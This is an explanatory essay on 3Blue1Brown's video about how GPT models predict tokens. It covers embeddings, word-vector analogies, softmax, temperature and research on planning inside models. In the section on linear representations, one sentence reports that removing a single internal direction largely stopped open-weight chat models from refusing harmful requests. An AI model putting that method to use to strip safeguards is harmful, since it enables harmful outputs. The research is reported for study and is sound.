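# 3Blue1Brown's "But what is a GPT?": the 2024 visual introduction to transformers

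## The video and its central idea: predict a token, add it, repeat

"But what is a GPT?" is a 27-minute animated video about how a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos for the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, published it on 1 April 2024. GPT stands for Generative Pretrained Transformer. The model is generative because it produces text, and pretrained because it has learned from a very large body of text and can be trained further. The transformer, the video's main subject, is a kind of neural network that Google introduced in 2017 for translation.

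The video is the fifth chapter of a series on deep learning. 3Blue1Brown's course page, *Neural Networks*, dates the earlier chapters to October and November 2017, so Sanderson returned to the subject after more than six years. He later gave the video a plainer title, *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (large language models). Justin Sun adapted it into a written version of the same title, which follows the narration closely (Sanderson and Sun, 2024).

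Sanderson covers in detail only the network's first step, which turns text into numbers, and its last, which turns numbers into probabilities for the next token. He leaves attention, which he calls the heart of the transformer, to a separate chapter published on 7 April 2024, and puts off multilayer perceptrons and training until after that. He spends about five minutes on background that any machine learning engineer would have had by 2017, and tells impatient viewers who already know it to skip ahead.

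### Weights and data

In machine learning, a programmer who wants a computer to label photographs sets up a flexible formula with adjustable numbers and tunes them using many examples of correct answers, instead of writing down the rules. Sanderson compares these numbers to knobs and dials. His smallest example is a straight line through data on house sizes and prices, which has two adjustable numbers, the slope and the intercept. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion.

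Engineers call these numbers weights because they enter the computation as multipliers in weighted sums. (This is "the only way" they enter, according to the narration, though Sanderson and Sun soften this to "for the most part".) The data being processed is held in vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the weights are held in matrices, which are tables. Multiplying a matrix with the rows (2, −1) and (0, 3) by the vector (4, 5) gives one weighted sum per row: 2 × 4 − 1 × 5 = 3, and 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15. The result is the vector (3, 15). Nearly all the arithmetic in a GPT looks like this at a much larger size, with simple non-linear functions in between, since a chain of matrix multiplications alone would amount to a single one. GPT-3's weights fill just under 28,000 matrices. Models use this uniform format because backpropagation, the algorithm that tunes the weights, works well at this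 scale only on models that follow it.

Sanderson colours weights blue or red and data grey, and asks viewers to keep the two distinct. In the small example, the four numbers in the matrix are weights. Training fixed them, and they stay the same for every user and every text, however much the model writes. The 4 and the 5 are data, which come from the text being processed.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In Sanderson and Sun's example, "cleverest" splits into "cle", "ve" and "rest". The model then represents each token as a vector. An attention block updates these vectors using information from other tokens' vectors, so "model" ends up with different vectors in "fashion model" and "machine learning model". A multilayer perceptron then applies the same operation to each vector separately. Attention blocks and multilayer perceptrons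 alternate many times, with some normalization steps that Sanderson skips. By the end, the last vector in the sequence should contain everything in the passage that helps predict the next token, and a final operation turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

### The loop

All this yields only one prediction. To generate text, a program runs the model in a loop, which Sanderson describes in the video's opening minutes. Someone supplies a piece of text, the model returns probabilities for the next token, the program draws one token at random in proportion to them and adds it to the end, and the process repeats with the longer text. Here are three rounds that begin with "The kettle began to". The probabilities are invented, and each token is a whole word or a full stop.

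| Round | Text going in | Probabilities for the next token | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The kettle began to | whistle 0.46, boil 0.31, sing 0.08, all others 0.15 | boil |
| 2 | The kettle began to boil | full stop 0.40, and 0.22, over 0.12, all others 0.26 | over |
| 3 | The kettle began to boil over | full stop 0.55, and 0.20, because 0.11, all others 0.14 | full stop |

The first draw went to "boil" although "whistle" was likelier, and from then on every prediction took "boil" into account. The chance of getting exactly this ending is the product of the three draws, 0.31 × 0.12 × 0.55, or about 2 percent. The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

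P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a product of this kind, so what a model can write is limited by how good its individual predictions are, not by the one-token-at-a-time process itself.

Sanderson says it doesn't feel as though this should work, then tries it. He runs GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, on his laptop and has it continue a story about a pi creature, the channel's mascot, which is shaped like the Greek letter. The story makes little sense. He switches to GPT-3, "the same basic model, just much bigger", and gets a sensible story in which the pi creature lives in a land of math and computation. With only one story from each model, luck could account for part of the contrast. But the loop was the same both times, so better predictions are the obvious explanation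 for the rest.

GPT-3 was already old in April 2024, but Sanderson uses its numbers, partly out of affection for the first large language model to attract worldwide attention outside the field, and partly because companies disclose much less about newer ones. The second reason still holds. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the amount of training text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top bracket on the form, and doesn't give the number of weights.

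Sanderson explains that the easiest way to turn a program that continues stories into a chatbot is to put a short text, called the system prompt, before everything the user types. The system prompt describes a conversation between a user and a helpful AI assistant. The user's question becomes the first line of the dialogue, and the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would answer. If the user asks how long to boil an egg, a good predictor of text continues with cooking times.

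### What "essentially" leaves out

According to Sanderson, repeated prediction and sampling is "essentially what's happening" in ChatGPT. He adds, without elaborating, that an "added step of training" is necessary to make the chatbot work well. His account of how the text is produced is sound. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the models studied at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as taking in tokens and producing new ones one at a time. The added training now plays a much larger role, though, and it changes what the probabilities mean.

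In pretraining, the model learns to give a high probability to the token that came next in existing text. In post-training, which covers the training after that, developers can have the model imitate example conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. They can also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't give the model any text to copy. In a simple version, the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a checker finds that three are right. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in those three more probable and the tokens in the other five less probable. The reward is for the finished solution, which may be thousands of tokens long.

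OpenAI reported in 2025 that it trained the reasoning models of the GPT-5 family this way, and said the same of GPT-5.6 in 2026. It says these models can produce a long internal chain of thought before answering, in which they try different strategies and catch mistakes. The loop produces this chain of thought token by token, just as it produces the answer. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also lists examples of real office work that experienced professionals created for it, and says that other AI models may supply practice material for reasoning and following instructions.

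After such training, a probability of 0.31 for "boil" is no longer an estimate of how often people write "boil" at that point, because it also reflects which continuations earned a reward. These models run the same loop as the one in the video, but after this training the results are far from GPT-3's stories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A viewer who took "predicting the next word" to mean imitating the average of the internet could not explain that score.

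### Is it only a table of word frequencies?

When the next chapter came out, people already disagreed about whether "predicting the next word" is a deflating description. In the April 2024 discussion of that chapter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, a user called mjburgess argued that there was nothing to explain. In mjburgess's account, a neural network fits a conditional probability distribution to text. "Mat" follows "the cat sat on the" because it is the most frequent word there in the data, and the network is "a model of those frequencies". mjburgess held that the real innovation was to arrange the computation so that graphics chips could do it at scale, and that everything of value in the output comes from the people who wrote the training text.

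The part about frequencies cannot be literally right. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens. No training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them, and a table of frequencies would have no entry for almost any paragraph a user might type. IanCal illustrated this with an invented word. He told a model that he had one "kjsdhlisrnj" and was adding another, then asked how many he had. The model answered two. mjburgess called this trivial because a number is the likely answer to "how many", and "two" is the likely number after one and another. But even if that explanation is right, the model has learned a pattern that holds for words it has never seen, which is more than counting which words follow which.

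nerdponx objected to the point about hardware. With unlimited clean data, perhaps any network would arrive at the same distribution in the end. Data is finite and noisy, however, and the architecture decides how much a model can get out of it. michaelt compared the whole argument to saying that a car engine "just" converts gasoline into motion, which is true and no help to anyone who wants to know what a gearbox does. Why, he asked, do models trained on misspelled text answer in correct spelling? fellendrone brought up post-training: few people use a model fresh from pretraining, and a model tuned to follow instructions has had to learn more than how to complete a nursery sentence.

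The best evidence in the thread was OthelloGPT, a small transformer that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its internal vectors represented the state of the board, which it had never seen. mjburgess replied that a game consists of exact rules, so a record of moves captures all of it, whereas text doesn't capture the physical world in the same way. A model writes that August weather is nice without ever having experienced August. This is a serious objection, but it concerns whether a model means anything by its words, which was not the original claim. A model could lack all experience of weather and still compute its predictions by something much richer than word counts.

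### Rhymes chosen before the line

A year later, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to see whether it ever prepares for words beyond the next one. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised the line and found the rhyme only at the last word, which is roughly what the team expected, according to Anthropic's plain-language account.

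To trace the computation, the researchers built a stand-in for the model from 30 million "features", components that mostly respond to one recognizable concept each. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break in the real model, the second line led to "habit" instead, and the words in the middle changed to fit. The same kind of intervention at other tokens had no effect. In 25 other poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

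The finding is compatible with the view that such models "only predict the next word", although Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasted the two. Claude still produced one token at a time, but the experiment showed that the computation behind the token "like" already involved the word "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues report that they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

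Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are secret. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) raised this problem in *What's the plan?* and studied 23 models with public weights instead. They could change the rhyme of the second line by altering a single vector near the end of the first, and they concluded that this kind of planning is universal in models with a billion or more weights. That conclusion is too strong, because they used whichever position worked best for each model, often the last word of the first line, and a model that simply refers back to that word when it needs a rhyme would react in the same way.

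Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use information about a coming rhyme or only contain it. In the larger models of three families, a simple classifier could identify the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break. They then swapped that vector for one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the lines switched to the new rhyme. Almost none did in any other model they tested, including one with 70 billion weights, so those models made little or no use of the rhyme information even when the vector contained it.

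In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), the latter of whom also worked on the Claude study, apply a stricter standard, under which the planned word must also shape the words that lead up to it. In the Qwen-3 family, they found little of this in couplets but a clear case in the much smaller task of choosing between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose the article before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The version with 14 billion weights usually got "an" right, and it did worse when the researchers switched off its features for "accountant".

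Next-token prediction alone can therefore teach a model to look one word ahead, but Hanna and Ameisen suspect that it puts little pressure on the model to look further. In pretraining, a model that would have written "a" is still given the correct "an" when it predicts the following token, so the mistake doesn't affect its later predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own "a", and they suggest that this may put more pressure on it to plan.

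## How words become vectors, and what directions between them mean

After showing "cleverest" in three pieces, Sanderson asks viewers to let him pretend that every token is a whole word, because people think in words and the examples become easier to follow. This simplification matters little for common English words, most of which have their own token. But a rarer word like "cleverest" enters the model as three vectors, for "cle", "ve" and "rest". These pieces also occur in other words, and the later blocks have to assemble the meaning of "cleverest" from their vectors.

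The pretence also hides that the model receives no letters. It receives each token as a position in a fixed list, so it can learn a token's spelling only indirectly, from text. In the split printed in *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, a space is part of the token after it, so the "rest" in "cleverest" and the separate word "rest" are different tokens with different vectors.

### One column per token

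The model gets these vectors from a table of weights, the embedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Here is an invented one with three tokens and two numbers per token:

| | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Second number | 1 | 1 | 4 |

To embed "dog", the program copies the second column, (3, 1). Multiplying the matrix by the vector (0, 1, 0) gives the same result, so the lookup can use the same matrix-multiplication format as other steps in the model. GPT-3's embedding matrix has 50,257 columns of 12,288 numbers each, for a total of 617,558,016 weights. Like the rest of the model's weights, they start out random.

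### Neighbours and differences

Three numbers can give the position of a point in a room, but nobody can draw 12,288 dimensions. For his animations, Sanderson projects the word vectors onto a three-dimensional slice of a space with many dimensions. Words that look close in the slice can be far apart in the full space, so a search for neighbours has to use all the numbers in each vector. The words Sanderson finds nearest to "tower" all have something tower-like about them. He also finds "cat" close to "beast" and "monster".

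These vectors appear to come from GloVe, a set of static word vectors that Stanford researchers released in 2014. Sanderson names the model only on screen, but he says that it is "not a transformer", so it isn't a GPT. GloVe gives the word "model" the same vector in fashion and in machine learning. The versions that Stanford NLP offers for download have between 25 and 300 numbers per word.

Sanderson says that words with similar meanings tend to lie close together, but in GloVe "similar" has to be taken loosely. In the University of Toronto course notes *GloVe Vectors*, "cat" is at a distance of 2.68 from "dog" but 4.45 from "kitten", and the nearest word to "white" is "black". GloVe learns from counts of which words occur near each other, so it places words close together when they appear near the same other words, as opposites often do.

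The difference between two word vectors is also a vector, which you can picture as an arrow from one word to the other. In the video, the arrow from "man" to "woman" is very similar to the one from "king" to "queen", so someone who didn't know the word for a female monarch could add woman − man to "king" and look for the nearest word. Sanderson says this "kind of" works. In his model, "queen" is farther from that point than the famous example suggests, presumably because texts don't use "queen" merely as the feminine of "king". Family words worked better. Adding Italy − Germany to "Hitler" gives a point very close to "Mussolini". Perhaps his favourite example, which works "in some models", is that adding Germany − Japan to "sushi" gives "bratwurst".

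### The dot product and the plurality test

To measure how well two vectors line up, Sanderson uses the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The dot product of (1, 2) with (3, 1) is 3 + 2 = 5, with (−2, 1) is −2 + 2 = 0, and with (−3, −1) is −3 − 2 = −5. A dot product is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

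Suppose "cat" is (3, 1, 0) and "cats" is (3, 2, 2). The difference, cats − cat, is (0, 1, 2). If this is a direction for plurality, other plurals should have a larger dot product with it than their singulars do. If "dog" is (4, 0, 1) and "dogs" is (4, 1, 2), their dot products with it are 2 and 5.

Sanderson runs this test on real vectors, and the plural nouns seem to score consistently higher than the singular ones. He then tries "one", "two", "three" and "four", and the values rise in that order. This second result is more striking because number words played no part in defining the direction. Still, the demonstration uses only a handful of words. A dot product also grows with the length of a vector, so part of the rise could come from length. Cosine similarity would remove this effect by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors.

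GloVe's training goal explains why such directions exist. According to Stanford NLP, training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two words equals the logarithm of their probability of occurring together. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so for "ice" and "steam":

(ice − steam) · solid = log [P(solid | ice) / P(solid | steam)]

If "solid" occurs eight times as often near "ice" as near "steam", the right-hand side is log 8, or about 2.1. If "gas" has the reverse pattern, it gets −2.1. "Water" occurs often near both and "fashion" rarely near either, so both get roughly zero. The arrow from "steam" to "ice" therefore separates solid things from gaseous ones. Plurality can work the same way, since words like "many" and "several" occur more often near "cats" and "dogs" than near "cat" and "dog".

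Sanderson presents meaningful directions as something a model tends to settle on during training, but GloVe's designers chose a training goal that would make differences between vectors carry meaning. His animations of GloVe vectors alone therefore can't show that a network trained only to predict text would also learn meaningful directions.

### Where the analogies came from

Better evidence came a year before GloVe, in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). Mikolov, Yih and Zweig took their vectors from a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. The vectors were the columns of the network's input table, which did the same job as GPT-3's embedding matrix. The table wasn't designed for analogies, yet king − man + woman came out very close to "queen". On 8,000 grammatical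 questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", their best vectors gave the right word 39.6 percent of the time. Guessing would be right a small fraction of one percent of the time.

Tomas Mikolov then moved to Google, where he worked on word2vec, a much faster method. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) already has Sanderson's sushi example, in a table of relationships that pairs Japan and sushi with Germany and bratwurst. The same row has tapas for France and pizza for the USA. Mikolov and colleagues estimate that the whole table would score only about 60 percent if answers had to match exactly.

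They also mention, in a parenthesis, that they discard the words in the question when they search for the answer. Without that rule, the most famous analogy often fails, as the numbers in the Toronto notes show. The notes list "queen" as the word nearest to king − man + woman, at a distance of 4.08. But the distance from that point to "king" is the length of woman − man, which is the same for any starting word. Another example in the notes gives that length as 3.36, the distance from "uncle" to uncle − man + woman. So "king" is also 3.36 from its target point, closer than "queen", but it is missing from the list because the code silently skips the nearest word.

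The "uncle" example works better. "Grandmother" and "niece" are both closer to the target than "uncle" is, and the skipped word, almost certainly "aunt", is even closer. This fits Sanderson's remark about family words.

*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) measured how common the problem is, using word2vec vectors and Google's set of analogy questions. When any word could be the answer, the nearest one was the starting word in 93 percent of cases. Even with the question words excluded, a correct answer may not depend on the direction added. The nearest neighbour of a singular noun, with no direction added, was its plural 70 percent of the time, and moving in the opposite direction still found the plural 45 percent of the time.

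However, adding the arrow in Linzen's tests gave an accuracy of 0.60 over all categories, against 0.24 for taking the nearest neighbour, so the results don't show that the arrows are meaningless. An arrow can point in the right direction but be too short to move the result far enough from the starting word.

*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) reports a similar drop, from 0.74 to 0.21, when the question words are allowed as answers. It focuses mainly on analogies such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", which people often cite as proof of bias. The usual code excludes the question words, so it cannot return "doctor" even if the vectors are unbiased. The Toronto notes call their own version of this result "very concerning", but the same arithmetic as before puts "doctor" closer to the target than "nurse". Nissim and colleagues stress that word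 vectors do contain human biases, but argue that analogies are a poor way to find them.

The objection applies to only part of the video. Sanderson says that "queen" is farther off than it should be. For "Mussolini" and "bratwurst", he doesn't say whether "Hitler" and "sushi" were allowed as answers, so those examples are weaker than they sound. The objection doesn't affect the plurality test, which compares dot products with a fixed direction and doesn't involve finding a nearest word.

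### Directions inside a language model

A transformer has many more vectors to examine than GloVe because every token's vector changes from block to block. The linear representation hypothesis holds that directions among these vectors carry meaning. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch formalized it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of their definition, in which a direction represents an attribute if adding some of it to the model's final vector makes that attribute more probable in the output. For example, adding a "female" direction after "Long live the" should raise the probability of "queen" relative to "king".

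Park, Choe and Veitch also addressed a problem that the video's pictures don't show, which is that we can't tell from a GPT's predictions alone which angles between its vectors are meaningful. A GPT scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a vector for that token. If the final vector is (3, 1) and two token vectors are (1, 2) and (−2, 1), the scores are 5 and −5, and the token vectors are perpendicular. Multiplying the first entry of the final vector by ten and dividing the first entry of each token vector by ten changes the final vector to (30, 1) and the token vectors to (0.1, 2) and (−0.2, 1). The scores are still 5 and −5, so every prediction stays the same, but the token vectors now point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. They proposed a different way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, chosen so that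 concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular.

Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from probes, which are simple classifiers used to find a direction in a model's vectors. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that found linear representations of place and time. It also cites Samuel Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction separating true statements from false ones across many topics. A probe shows only that the information is present. The model may make little use of it, as with the coming rhymes.

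Interventions are more convincing than pictures of static word vectors because they can show that a direction in a transformer affects its behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with public weights. In each, they found one direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones.

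Sanderson says it matters that the space has many distinct directions. GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 dimensions, so at most 12,288 directions can all be exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in that space are typically about half a degree off a right angle, compared with about eight degrees in 50 dimensions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the related superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, with some interference between them.

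Some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. The circle puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a single direction would put them at opposite ends. Moving two days later is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. Interventions on two models indicated that they use the circle to answer questions like "what is two days after Monday?"

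*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that a vector is just a sum of concept vectors, which raises another difficulty. "A red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball" contain the same four concepts, so their sums would be identical. A model that can tell them apart must also represent which colour goes with which object. The paper connects interpretability research with vector symbolic architectures, an older line of work on storing this kind of structured information in vectors.

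The hypothesis is therefore hard to judge as a whole. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. For example, anyone who treats the stretched and unstretched vectors above as the same model can't also claim that "perpendicular" has its ordinary meaning. There is good evidence that many concepts correspond to directions, which is all that Sanderson's explanation requires. The days of the week are a counterexample to the claim that every concept does.

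### How a vector gathers context

The column that the model copies from the embedding matrix contains no information about the surrounding sentence. Sanderson follows the vector for "king" as the blocks change it. By the end, it may point in a direction for a king who lived in Scotland, who murdered the previous king, and whom the text describes in Shakespearean language. This description fits Macbeth, though Sanderson doesn't name him. His example in the next chapter is "tower". After "Eiffel", its vector should move towards Paris, France and things made of iron. If "miniature" comes before "Eiffel", the vector should also move away from large, tall things.

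The model can't draw on text outside its context size, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. For GPT-3 the limit was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. At full length, the data passing through the network is a table of 2,048 columns with 12,288 numbers each, about 25 million in all. If a conversation runs to 2,500 tokens and the program keeps only the latest 2,048, the first 452 have no influence on the next prediction. Sanderson says this is why early versions of ChatGPT seemed to lose track of long conversations. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a limit of a million tokens in 2024, nearly 500 times GPT-3's, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 2025.

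## From the last vector to the next word: unembedding, softmax and temperature

Sanderson skips the blocks to explain the network's final step, using a passage about Harry Potter that mentions a least favorite teacher and stops at the word "Professor". A well-trained network that has learned the contents of the books should give "Snape" a high probability. The prediction comes from the last vector alone, here the one for "Professor".

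### 50,257 scores

GPT-3 first multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 12,288 numbers for each of the model's 50,257 tokens. The dot product of a token's row with the final vector is that token's score, or logit. In a made-up example with three tokens and two numbers per vector, the final vector is (1, 2) and the rows are (0, 1) for "Snape", (1, 0) for "Lupin" and (2, −1) for "owl". The logits are then 2, 1 and 0.

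At full size, this step takes about 618 million multiplications for every new token. GPT-2's code also normalizes the final vector just before this step, one of the normalizations Sanderson skips. The results can be any real numbers, as *Language model head*, Modular's tutorial on rebuilding GPT-2, points out. They can be negative or far above 1, and they don't have to add up to 1, so they can't serve as probabilities yet.

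### Softmax

The second step is the softmax function. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by their sum:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. "Snape" gets 0.67, "Lupin" 0.24 and "owl" 0.09. In the written version of *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, Sanderson and Sun explain that softmax is "soft" because it also gives weight to the other large values, whereas a "hard" maximum would pick out "Snape" and discard the rest.

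The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is e times as probable, whether the logits are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. GPT-2's code can therefore subtract the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating without changing the probabilities. Without this step, a logit of 1,000 would produce a number too large for the computer's format.

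Sanderson tells viewers that all they really need to know is that the largest values end up closest to 1 and the smaller ones very close to 0. That is a fair summary for a short list, but with 50,257 tokens the small probabilities add up. If all the other logits were equal and the logit for "Snape" were 10 higher, "Snape" would get a probability of only 0.30. A lead of about 15 would raise it to 0.98.

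### A prediction at every position

The model uses only the last vector in the final layer to predict the next token, although that layer contains thousands of others, each with its own context. Sanderson explains that training is much more efficient if every vector in the layer predicts the token right after it. While the model is generating text, the vector for "least" still yields a prediction of what follows "least", but the text already contains the next token there, so only the last vector predicts something unknown.

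The training text is complete, so each of these predictions has a correct answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes training on sequences of 2,048 tokens, with short documents packed together to fill them. Training used 300 billion tokens in total, or about 146 million sequences. If only the last position in each sequence had counted, the same computation would have given about 146 million predictions to learn from instead of roughly 300 billion.

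This works only if no position has access to the answer, so the attention blocks let each vector receive information only from its own token and earlier ones. A copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 code on DagsHub does this by subtracting ten billion from the attention score of every later token. A separate softmax inside the attention blocks then gives those tokens a weight of zero.

Training measures each prediction by its loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

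loss = −ln p(correct token)

In the small example, "Snape" has a probability of 0.665, so the loss is 0.41. If the next word had been "owl", with a probability of 0.09, the loss would have been 2.41. A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8, at every position.

The loss also determines how the logits should change. Its slope with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. For "Snape", "Lupin" and "owl" the slopes are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. Training therefore pushes the logit for "Snape" up and the other two down, "Lupin" more than "owl" because its probability was higher. Backpropagation then calculates how each weight in the network contributed to those logits.

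One of Brown and colleagues' tests, LAMBADA, closely resembles the Snape example. The model has to predict the last word of a passage, and the passages are chosen so that the final sentence alone isn't enough to predict it. GPT-3 got 76 percent right with no examples, and 86 percent when the prompt began with a few solved passages. Brown and colleagues suggest that the examples helped by indicating that the missing word must end the sentence. Without that cue, an ordinary language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. The test counts those words as wrong, even though they are valid next-token predictions.

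### One unembedding matrix or none of its own?

In his running count of GPT-3's weights, Sanderson adds 617,558,016 for the embedding matrix and the same number again for the unembedding matrix, bringing the total so far to "a little over a billion". GPT-2 uses one matrix for both steps. Its code looks up each incoming token in a table called "wte" and, after the last block, multiplies the final vector by the same table to get the logits.

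Brown and colleagues write that GPT-3 has the same architecture as GPT-2, except that some of its attention layers look at only part of the text. That suggests a shared matrix, and the count of weights can test it. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers has an attention block with 4 × 12,288² weights and a multilayer perceptron with 8 × 12,288²:

96 × 12 × 12,288² = 173,946,175,488

Adding one token matrix gives 174.6 billion parameters, and adding two gives 175.2 billion. Both round to 175 billion, so the rounded figure doesn't show which count is correct. But in a table of training compute, Brown and colleagues list 174,600 million parameters, which fits one matrix.

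The smallest GPT-3 model gives stronger evidence for a single, shared token matrix, because that matrix makes up much more of the model. With 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the model has 84.9 million weights in its blocks, 38.6 million in its token matrix, and 1.6 million in the table that encodes each token's position. These add up to 125 million, which matches the reported total. A second token matrix would have raised it to 164 million.

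GPT-3 almost certainly uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so Sanderson counts its 618 million weights twice. The extra weights are about 0.35 percent of the total, and the steps he describes are the same either way. The mistake is easy to make because programs that rebuild these models often define the output layer as a separate component.

With shared weights, the vector that represents "Professor" at the input is also the row that scores "Professor" as a possible next token. If the blocks left the vector unchanged, "Professor" would tend to get a high score, so the blocks have to turn the vector away from "Professor" and towards "Snape".

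### Temperature

Before a program draws a token, it can divide every logit by a number called the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/T)

Sanderson says T is called the temperature because it vaguely resembles temperature in some thermodynamics equations. At T = 1 the formula is the ordinary softmax. The table shows the probabilities for the same three logits at other temperatures. Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

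| Temperature | Snape (logit 2) | Lupin (logit 1) | owl (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

"Snape" is 7.4 times as probable as "Lupin" at T = 0.5 and only 1.2 times as probable at T = 5. Temperature changes how often the model samples a token other than the most probable one, but it doesn't change the logits or the order of the tokens.

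### Goldilocks and the web artist

In *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, Sanderson has GPT-3 continue "Once upon a time, there was a" at two temperatures. At temperature zero, it writes what he calls a trite derivative of Goldilocks. At the higher temperature, the story begins more originally, with a young web artist from South Korea, but quickly turns into nonsense.

Sanderson needed a workaround for the second story because OpenAI's interface didn't accept temperatures above 2. He calls this limit arbitrary and attributes it to the company not wanting its tool to be seen producing nonsense. The interface did return the 20 most probable next tokens with their probabilities, so he raised each probability to the power 1/5 and sampled the next token from the result.

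This is the same as setting T = 5. Write Z for the sum of all the exponentials, so that pᵢ = exp(xᵢ)/Z. Then

pᵢ^(1/5) = exp(xᵢ/5) / Z^(1/5)

The factor Z^(1/5) is the same for every token, so it cancels when the new values are divided by their sum. This leaves exp(xᵢ/5) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/5), the softmax at T = 5, computed without knowing the logits.

The sum covers only 20 tokens, however, and that makes a large difference. Take the earlier case in which one logit is 15 higher than all the others:

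| | Probability of the favourite |
|---|---|
| T = 1, all 50,257 tokens | 0.98 |
| T = 2, all 50,257 tokens | 0.03 |
| T = 5, all 50,257 tokens | 0.0004 |
| T = 5, only the top 20 | 0.51 |

In a real model, the logits below the highest aren't all equal, so the collapse at T = 2 is usually less drastic. Still, the example shows the problem with high temperatures. Each unsuitable token remains improbable, but tens of thousands of them together outweigh the few suitable ones. Sanderson kept only the 20 most likely tokens, which removed nearly all the unsuitable ones, so his story was much more coherent than it would have been at T = 5 with the full vocabulary. It still fell apart, because every poor choice stays in the text. If one draw in ten is bad, the chance of generating 20 tokens without a bad one is about 12 percent.

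### What happens at zero

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Sanderson's "all of the weight goes to the maximum value" describes the limit as T approaches zero. At T = 0.1, "Lupin" is already about 22,000 times less probable than "Snape". At a temperature of zero, programs therefore skip the random draw and choose the token with the largest logit, which engineers call greedy sampling.

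Taking the most probable token each time doesn't necessarily produce the most probable text. In the invented kettle example, "whistle" had a probability of 0.46 and "boil" 0.31, so a greedy program would write "whistle". But if the most probable token after "whistle" has a probability of 0.25, that pair has a probability of 0.115, less than the 0.124 for "boil" followed by a full stop. For tasks with free-form answers, Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial texts, four in their case, and compares them as they grow.

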